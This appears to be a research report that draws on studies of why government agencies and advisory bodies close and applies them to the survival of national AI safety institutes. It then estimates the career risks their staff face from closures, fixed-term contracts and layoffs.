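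Government agencies, at least newer ones, do not live forever, contrary to common belief. Glor (2013) compared mortality rates across published studies of public, private and nonprofit organizations and found the highest average rates in the US federal government. Glor had expected businesses to have the highest.

### The danger of middle youth

Older theories disagreed about how an agency's age affects its chance of survival. One view, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, was that agencies gain allies as they age, so the risk should be highest at the start and fall steadily. But theories of agency design imply that a new agency should be fairly safe, because the coalition that created it is still in power, and that the risk should rise as the coalition breaks up.

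Carpenter and Lewis proposed a different explanation, based on how politicians learn. A politician cannot know in advance whether a new agency will fail or defy instructions, and finds out only through occasional bad events, such as a scandal. Let Z(t) be the total losses an agency has caused by year t, and λ the yearly loss expected from an average agency. Leaving aside a starting value, the politician in effect watches

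S(t) = Z(t) − λt

and closes the agency when S(t) first passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because closure is hard to reverse and waiting brings more information. A new agency has no record of failure, so its risk begins near zero. The risk rises as the worst agencies reveal themselves and falls again once mostly the better ones are left.

The data fit this pattern reasonably well. An agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after its creation and then declines. The exact year is uncertain, since one of Carpenter and Lewis's models gives nearly the same risk in year two and others put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years. They also allowed for changes of party, so the pattern does not simply reflect the electoral calendar.

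The best-known closures of science-advice bodies came much later. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the Administrative Conference, the Science Council of Canada, Canada's Round Table and the Danish Board of Technology each lasted 20 to 35 years. This is only weak evidence against the peak, because a body that closes after four years has had less time to gain the alumni and admirers who make a closure famous.

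The same theory predicts that governments will close agencies less often when money is short, because closing one costs money at first, for severance pay and for moving its work elsewhere. The US data fit this prediction. A federal budget balance better by about $100 billion, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly 50 percent higher hazard rate of closure. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that higher government debt raised the risk for bodies in their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones. Budget pressure is therefore a poor predictor by itself, even though governments often give it as the reason for a closure.

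### New parties and new ministers

Lewis tested the effect of politics with a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard rate. The rate was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president was from a different party than the president under whom the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, presumably because a divided government is more likely to include someone who will defend the agency.

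The risk was greatest when one party had full control at the agency's creation and the other party had full control later. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236 percent, apparently by adding the separate percentages, but effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying the published estimates gives a hazard rate nearly five times as high.

In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell found that federal programs were more likely to end or shrink when the party makeup of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

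Greasley and Hanretty found that a British body's survival did not depend on how far the current government stood, on a left-right scale, from the one that had created it. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect. One might expect party changes to matter even more in Britain, because a single party usually controls the government and the House of Commons. They suggest that British governments may not build partisan bodies to begin with, that parties may hold back for fear of retaliation, or that the bodies may adapt enough to satisfy new ministers. The last explanation fits the British and American AI institutes, both of which took new names and shifted their emphasis within about eight months of a new government.

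But politics still matters in Britain. Greasley and Hanretty found more closures under right-wing governments, at least when public debt was not very high. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, which mostly deliver services and which Greasley and Hanretty left out. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media coverage. How well an agency met its targets made no difference, and the replacements performed no better. Ministers change far more often than governing parties do, so a body can be at risk in years when comparing parties would not reveal it.

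The party that created a body can also end it. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83 percent did so while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. Many were emergency bodies, and those that provided relief from poverty and unemployment lasted an average of eight years.

### The higher risk for advisers

Greasley and Hanretty's study is especially useful here because purely advisory bodies make up 47 percent of its agency-years. Bodies with executive tasks, such as giving grants or enforcing rules, had a 46 percent lower hazard rate (the chance of ending in a given year) than advisory ones. Advisory bodies rarely have their own budgets and often have few staff, so they are cheap to close.

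Greasley and Hanretty also sorted the bodies by purpose. Regulators were about half as likely to end as bodies that represented citizens or interest groups. Expert bodies were about a quarter less likely to end than representative bodies, but the evidence for this is weaker. Governments may hesitate to close a regulator because investors rely on stable rules, whereas fewer people outside government base their plans on expert reports.

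The average yearly closure rate for US advisory committees since 1997 is close to Lewis's rate for agencies, but it varies widely from year to year. In fiscal year 2025 the government closed about 15 percent of its committees, though many of these closures were partly mergers. Two-thirds of bodies would survive ten years at a yearly closure risk of 4 percent, and about half would at 7 percent.

### Does a founding statute protect a body?

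Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as others in Lewis's models, which also account for changes of party, war, unemployment and whether an agency was meant to be temporary. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about 65 percent less likely to end in a given year than those created by a president's executive order, while agencies created by a department were about 32 percent less likely. An agency created by a department was therefore nearly twice as likely to end in a given year as one created by statute.

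The usual explanation involves veto players, the people or chambers that must consent before the law can change. Opponents of a US agency normally need the House, the Senate and the president to repeal its act, but they may need only a cabinet secretary to close a body that the secretary created. Clinton's 1993 order shows the difference, since it cut discretionary advisory committees by more than a third in three years, while the number of other committees fell only from 472 to 470.

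Part of the apparent effect of a statute probably comes from the support that produced it. A proposal that many legislators like is more likely to become law, and the resulting body is more likely to keep their support. Suppose 100 bodies have broad support and a 2 percent risk of ending each year, while another 100 have narrow support and a 5 percent risk. A statute does not change the risk in either group, but 80 of the broadly supported bodies have one, compared with 20 of the others. Bodies with statutes would then end at a rate of 2.6 percent a year, and bodies without them at 4.4 percent. A researcher who could not measure support would conclude that statutes cut the risk by about 40 percent.

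The New Deal bodies allow a partial check because they all began under the same president and party, during the same economic crisis. The 25 that Congress created by law lasted an average of 37 years, while the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted an average of less than nine. Boin and colleagues found that a statute had no significant effect after they controlled for other characteristics. But their model mainly compares the 25 with a middle group whose legal origin was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Comparing the 25 directly with the eight implies a hazard rate about a third lower for bodies with a statute, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

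The two Australian climate bodies are the best-matched pair. Only the one established by an act of parliament survived, but it also had legal duties and political defenders that the other lacked.

There are also many counterexamples, including OTA and the Administrative Conference, which both had statutes when Congress stopped their funding. Under Lewis's model, 1995 should have been a comparatively safe year because Republicans controlled Congress and a Democrat was president. But having many veto players protects only a body's legal existence, and it can endanger a budget that both chambers must approve every year.

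Acts of Parliament did not save Canada's Science Council or its National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, because a majority government could repeal those acts. Several bodies without such legislation have lasted for years, including the US president's outside science council and Canada's chief science advisor.

The evidence suggests that a statute reduces the risk of abolition where a body's opponents do not control every step needed for repeal. The reduction is probably smaller than the half that Lewis estimates, because the models cannot separate the effect of a statute from the effect of the support that produced it. A statute helps little against a majority government or annual budget cuts, but it can make revival easier, as it did for the Administrative Conference.

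### Other features of design

Legislators can also try to insulate a body from politics. According to Boin and colleagues, Lewis's later book on agency design found that agencies were more likely to survive if they were outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, or had limits on how many appointees could come from one party. New governments may remove such protections. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* follows Swedish agencies from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganize them to do this.

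Among the New Deal bodies, independence from any larger organization seems to have made a body more vulnerable for about its first five and a half years and safer afterward. Leadership by a board or commission instead of one administrator seems to have had a similar effect, but the change came after about six and a half years. A young body may need a large host's protection, while an older one can become a target for cuts within the host's budget. If this holds today, the draft bill to move the US AI center out of NIST could put the center at greater risk at first. But these results come from only 63 bodies, all founded in the 1930s.

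Boin and colleagues found no significant link between a New Deal body having an expiry date and ending sooner. The House bill that would write the AI center into law for five years might therefore be better than nothing, even for people who want the center to last much longer. But only eleven of the New Deal bodies had expiry dates, which is too few to settle the question, and a body that must seek renewal gives its opponents a fixed date to try to end it.

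### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main science-advice bodies and AI institutes on the factors these studies examine. "New party" means a different party had won control of the government or legislature in the two years before the outcome. "Constituency" means the people with the most reason to defend the body, and identifying them is partly a matter of judgment. A dash means no useful figure is available.

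| Body | Founded by | New party | Size | Constituency | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Act | Yes | 143 staff | Committee leaders | Annual | Defunded 1995 |
| General Accounting Office, 1995 | Act | Yes | Thousands of staff | All of Congress | Annual | Survived large cuts |
| Administrative Conference | Act | Yes | About $2 million | Lawyers, judges, agencies | Annual | Defunded 1995, revived 2010 |
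| President's Science Advisory Committee | President | No | Part-time panel | President, scientists | — | Emptied 1973 |
| Office of Science and Technology | Reorganization plan | No | — | President | Annual | Abolished 1973, replaced 1976 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Act | Yes, several times | About 20 to 45 posts of its own | President, science groups | Annual, plus borrowed staff | Survives, often resized |
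| President's outside science council (PCAST) | Executive order | Yes, several times | Part-time panel | President | — | Survives, with gaps |
| US discretionary advisory committees | Agencies | Yes, 1993 and 2025 | Mostly part-time panels | Host agencies, members | Agency budgets | Many closed or merged |
| European Commission's chief adviser | Commission president | No | One post | Commission president | Commission budget | Replaced by a group |
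| Science Council of Canada | Act | No | C$2.5 million after 1985 cut | Researchers | Annual | Closed 1992 |
| Canada's national science advisor | Prime minister | Yes | C$0.8 million | Prime minister | Annual | Closed 2008, role restored 2017 |
| Canada's Round Table | Government, later act | No | — | Environmental groups | Annual | Closed 2013 |
| Canada's chief science advisor | Government | No | — | Ministers, researchers | Annual | Survives |
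| Australia's Climate Commission | Government | Yes | A$1.6 million | Public | Government grant | Closed 2013, continued as charity |
| Australia's Climate Change Authority | Act | Yes | — | Labor and Greens | Annual | Survived, shrank, recovered |
| Danish Board of Technology | Act | Yes | — | Parliament, paying clients | Grant and paid projects | Closed 2012, continued as foundation |
| US AI center | Department | Yes | $10 million, plus a loan | AI companies, some legislators | Annual, plus a two-year loan | Survives, weakened |
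| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Yes | £60 million for research | Prime minister, security agencies, companies | Multi-year settlement | Survives |
| EU AI Office | Commission; duties in law | No | More than 125 staff | Officials who enforce the AI Act | Commission budget | Survives |
| South Korea's institute | Government; law permits it | Yes | — | Both main parties | Government budget | Survives |
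| Institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia | Governments | No | Varies | Host organizations | Government budgets | Survive |

Whether a body's opponents needed anyone else's agreement to end it mattered more to its survival than whether it had a statutory basis or had recently faced a new party in power. Excluding the discretionary committees, which are counted as a group, ten bodies ended. Five of the ten had a statutory basis, and five had just faced a new party in power, but so had several survivors. In Australia, Abbott needed the Senate's votes to end the Climate Change Authority but could end the Climate Commission without anyone else's agreement. Canada's government had been in power for six years when it closed the Round Table, about a year after winning a majority.

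Although this comes close to saying that bodies end when somebody can end them, it is useful because an analyst can ask beforehand who controls a body's legal existence, money and access, and which of those people want it to continue.

The effect of size on survival is hard to judge because the table contains only one large body, the General Accounting Office. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a proxy for size and found no clear effect.

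A broad constituency seems to help, though its clearest effect in these cases is on what happens after a body is abolished or defunded. The Climate Commission had donors, the Danish board had clients, and the Administrative Conference had Supreme Court justices and the American Bar Association. All three continued or returned. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* argues that a strong network around an agency helps it resist closure, and applies this idea to OTA, two transport regulators that Congress also closed, and the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived attempts to close it.

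Strong support may seem to predict survival only because we judge its strength after learning whether the body survived. If six more conferees had supported the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, its 220 votes in the House would now look like proof of deep support. A fair test would measure a body's users and allies before anyone tried to close it. The large studies have not done this for science advice.

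Independent income may also help a body survive. James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on government appropriations were somewhat more likely to survive, and the Council of Canadian Academies, which began with an endowment, has outlasted the office that helped create it. Few advice bodies can raise independent income, because their main customer is the government.

### Where the AI institutes fall

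The US AI center looks vulnerable on paper because it has no statute, a small annual appropriation and much more public attention than its size would suggest. Its fifth anniversary is in November 2028, near the peak of the age curve and in the same month as a presidential election.

Lewis's estimates can give a rough idea of the institute's risk of being abolished in 2025. In 2024 it had a friendly president and a divided government, but in 2025 it had an unfriendly president whose party also controlled Congress. Together these changes multiply the hazard rate by about 3.3. The sample's average rate of 3.8 percent mixes safe and dangerous years, and adjusting for this gives a risk of about 2 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025.

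These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since Lewis's agencies were mostly larger and the model doesn't account for Trump or AI. Still, on these numbers, even an unprotected body would probably have survived 2025. If the British and South Korean institutes faced a similar 7 percent risk, the chance that all three would survive was about 80 percent. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that AI institutes have special protection.

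The return of divided government in January 2027 should reduce the risk of outright abolition. However, Lewis's method would code the new Democratic House as unfriendly, because Republicans controlled the House when Biden's administration created the institute. The method does not account for which party wanted the body.

The UK institute has no more legal protection than the US center, but it has more money and closer ties to the head of government. Research by James and colleagues suggests that a new minister or prime minister who wants to make a mark could threaten the institute, even if Labour stays in power. The institute survived one such change when Burnham took office in July 2026.

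The EU AI Office is probably the safest of these bodies, because its legal duty to enforce the AI Act makes it more like the regulators in the British data. South Korea's law gives its institute weaker protection, and the institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia have not yet faced a change of governing party.

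## What the record implies for careers at government AI safety bodies

The chance that a government closes its AI institute is only part of the career risk for its staff. People can also lose their jobs while an institute stays open, and those who lose them in a closure may soon find better ones.

### Closure, job loss and harm to a career

Careers at government AI safety bodies carry three separate risks: the body may close, a person may lose their job while the body continues, or losing the job may do lasting harm to the person's career, for instance through long unemployment or a move out of the field. Britain abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026, but its AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office and continued operating. Collin Burns lost the job of directing the Commerce Department's AI center, as Mitchell reported, but the center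 stayed open. Peter Blair lost a job when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but later held a senior post at the National Academies.

If a body has the same chance h of closing each year, the chance that it closes during an employee's three-year stay is 1 − (1 − h)³. Illustrative yearly risks of 2, 5 and 10 percent give about 6, 14 and 27 percent over three years. The large studies of public bodies found average yearly rates between 0.3 and 7.4 percent, so 10 percent would be unusually high. The real risk also varies from year to year.

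An employee is more likely to lose their job than the institute is to close. Suppose that an institute has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, that everyone loses their job if it does, and that in any other year each employee has a 5 percent chance of dismissal or non-renewal. The chance of losing the job within three years is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.95)³, or about 26 percent. If one in five people who lose their jobs suffers lasting harm, that is about 5 percent of those who start. If half do, it is 13 percent. These numbers are also invented, but the risk of lasting harm depends heavily on what happens after a job loss, and there is less data on that than on the other steps.

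### Two-year contracts in Britain

The UK institute hires many of its specialists for fixed periods. British civil servants are normally hired through open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, can allow exceptions. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute was seeking people whom employers typically move from application to first day within a week. The Commission let the institute make a number of appointments without asking permission each time, under conditions such as technical interviews and regular reporting. DSIT's *Response*, a reply to questions about hiring since July 2024, says that many of the department's recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute, some of them on short-term appointments.

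The best public record is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which names 15 people the institute appointed, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment and several engineers who probably made the list because of their pay, not their rank. All 15 appointments were temporary and approved for 24 months. If these people started around the time of notification, their contracts will run out between April and October 2027. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and people whose names the government withheld, so it cannot show what share of the institute's staff is temporary.

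For these 15 people, the end of the contract is a bigger threat to the job than the institute's closure. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, the institute has about a 10 percent chance of closing within two years, whereas the contract will end unless somebody extends it. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms*, the Commission must approve any fixed-term appointment by exception that lasts more than two years, and any new exception for the same person within 12 months of the last one. Staff could presumably stay by winning an openly advertised post instead.

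Reorganizations also hurt staff more when their contracts are short. After the government disbanded DSIT, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that an organization like its successor would take 12 months to get going, Computer Weekly reported. He asked for reassurance that the AI institute would keep up its momentum. A year of disruption would take up half of a 24-month contract.

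### Pay and protection

*Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, an AI Security Institute job advert from before the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, offers £85,000 to £135,000 a year. At the lowest level, £42,495 of that is base salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". At the highest, the base is £68,770 and the allowance can reach £66,230. A tester who moved to an ordinary civil service job at the same grade would probably lose the allowance, which is about half of their pay. The government also pays 28.97 percent of salary into a pension, or £24,624 a year for someone on £85,000.

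Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. The pay gap is harder to measure because AI companies often pay partly in shares, whose value can change a lot.

The advert mentions a scheme that offers interviews to civil servants at risk of redundancy if they meet a vacancy's minimum requirements. OTA's analysts had no comparable route into other government jobs. The advert does not specify whether the scheme covers people whose temporary contracts expire, and it leaves the detailed terms of employment to a separate document. Existing civil servants can also join the institute on loan and agree beforehand on the grade at which they will return, so a policy official on loan risks much less than a researcher who leaves a company for a two-year contract.

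### The American layoffs of 2025

The US AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old when President Trump returned to office, so many of its staff were probably still on probation. The government can dismiss new federal employees more easily during this period. Carpenter and Lewis found that a new agency's risk of closure starts low, but its employees may have the least protection from dismissal in those early years.

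On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute, expected to be fired imminently. It described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported plans to fire up to about 500 people. Some had received verbal notice, but the final scope was still undecided. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that NIST had roughly 3,400 employees and called the institute "effectively done for".

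The dismissals on March 3 were far smaller. NIST let 73 probationary employees go, about 2 percent of its workforce, according to Axios (2025). None of the 73 were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor program. Axios gives no figure for the AI institute. Its testers seem to have been spared, but the other 31 could have included some of its policy or administrative staff.

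The gap between 500 reported layoffs and 73 actual ones is a good reason to treat reports of planned layoffs cautiously. But the threat of layoffs can lead people to leave an institute even if the layoffs never happen, and the count of 73 would not include anyone who took another job in February.

Severance would support a dismissed US tester only briefly. Federal law normally gives eligible employees one week's basic pay for each of their first ten years of service, so someone with three years would get about three weeks' pay. OTA's staff could draw their salaries for up to 60 days.

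Transformer suggests that writing the US center into law would give it stability and help it attract talent. That is plausible, but a statute protecting the center's existence would not by itself protect a new employee on probation.

### Where staff have gone

No AI institute in these countries has closed, so there is no group of laid-off testers to study. The evidence comes from the careers of a few named people, most of whom seem to have left by choice.

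Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk advisor at the UK institute, is now a senior research program manager at the Constellation Institute, a US AI safety nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He now mentors AI safety researchers, so the new job draws on much the same knowledge. Jade Leung has stepped back from full-time work but remains in government as the UK institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office said she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the UK institute's founders, left the civil service earlier, in August 2024, after two years in technology policy (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)).

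Some people have stayed through much upheaval. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still head of AI safety at the US center in July 2026, according to Transformer. Others have left. ABC News reported the departures in November but did not say how many there were.

The US center is small enough that even a few departures matter. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for its top administrative job, puts the UK institute's staff at about 200. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many people as the US center, so the center probably has fewer than 70. Reuters reported that the White House planned to take three of the center's senior officials, who would make up at least 4 percent of its staff.

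Official figures on how many people leave either institute, why they leave and what they do next are hard to find. MPs could obtain some of them for Britain through parliamentary questions. In October 2025 a minister told an MP that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, an older government team working on AI ethics, had the equivalent of 32.9 full-time staff in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025)). Another question that autumn, about how many DSIT staff had lost their jobs after probation, covered the whole department (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)), but an MP could ask the same about the AI institute alone.

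### How far the older closures apply

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) resembled today's AI safety institutes in some respects. It had a small expert staff whose knowledge was useful to other employers, and AI testers' knowledge is too. The UK institute's cyber researchers, for example, build simulated computer networks and measure how well AI models can break into them. OTA also drew on as many as 1,500 outside experts and leaders in some years, which gave its analysts wide contacts. The UK institute has built similar contacts by funding more than 60 research teams through its Alignment Project. If an institute closed, many outsiders could vouch for its staff.

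Demand for the skills of AI safety staff is much stronger now than it was for those of OTA's analysts in 1995, who were looking for work while other congressional agencies were shrinking. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was recruiting specialists to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These subjects overlap closely with the government institutes' work. During the 2025 layoffs, Axios noted that dismissed science and technology staff might not want to return to government because private-sector demand for them was high. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) and a former Commerce official speaking to Axios (2025) warned in February 2025 about what the government would lose, but skills that are hard for a government to replace are usually in demand elsewhere.

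But much of this demand comes from a few companies, which could all cut back at once. If a government closed its institute because political interest in AI safety had faded, companies might also feel less pressure to employ safety staff. The strong job market of 2026 is therefore only a rough guide to the one testers would face after a closure.

Testers may also have less public work to show employers. OTA's analysts left with finished reports, but the US center has mostly stopped publishing its assessments of models. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents for their 2026 models, credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. Having less public work probably matters little to Christiano, who was well known before joining, but it matters more to someone whose first serious research is in an unpublished assessment. The UK institute's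 cyber researchers are in a better position, since writing papers and blog posts is part of their job.

Conflict-of-interest rules can complicate a move to the companies that want testers most. US federal employees who are negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of official matters that would affect its finances. After leaving, they may not represent the company before the government on specific matters they worked on personally. Britain's Business Appointment Rules allow the government to delay a civil servant's move to an outside employer or attach conditions to it. It is unclear how often these rules have delayed an AI tester's move. The rules address a real conflict of interest, which short contracts make worse. Testers who have only two years in government must think about their next job early, and their most likely employers include the companies whose models they test. Company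 experience can also count against someone in government, as it apparently did in Burns's case.

### Are these jobs a safe bet?

There is a fairly strong case that these jobs are safe for experienced technical staff. Their institutes have survived so far, the 2025 layoffs at NIST spared technical employees, and companies are hiring people to do similar work. Even if a contract ended early, a good tester could probably find another job faster than most of OTA's analysts did.

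But successful alumni are poor evidence for this because, as with OTA, they are easier to find than alumni who struggled. The UK institute also set out to recruit people whom other employers already wanted, including senior researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If one of them later gets a senior job, the institute may have helped, or the person may have been likely to get such a job anyway.

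The case is also weaker for people who do not test models. Up to half of the UK institute's employees work in policy, operations and other roles. Some are probably permanent civil servants who could move to other departments. Others may have specialized in AI policy without learning the technical skills that companies are short of. The record of OTA's support staff is too limited to show how such people would fare.

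The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that experienced testers run a low risk of lasting harm while companies keep hiring. A researcher could check part of this claim by following the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's list after their contracts end in 2027. Because the list names them before anyone knows how they will fare, the study would include any who struggle to find work. They are among the institute's better-paid staff, however, so they would probably still fare better than their junior colleagues.
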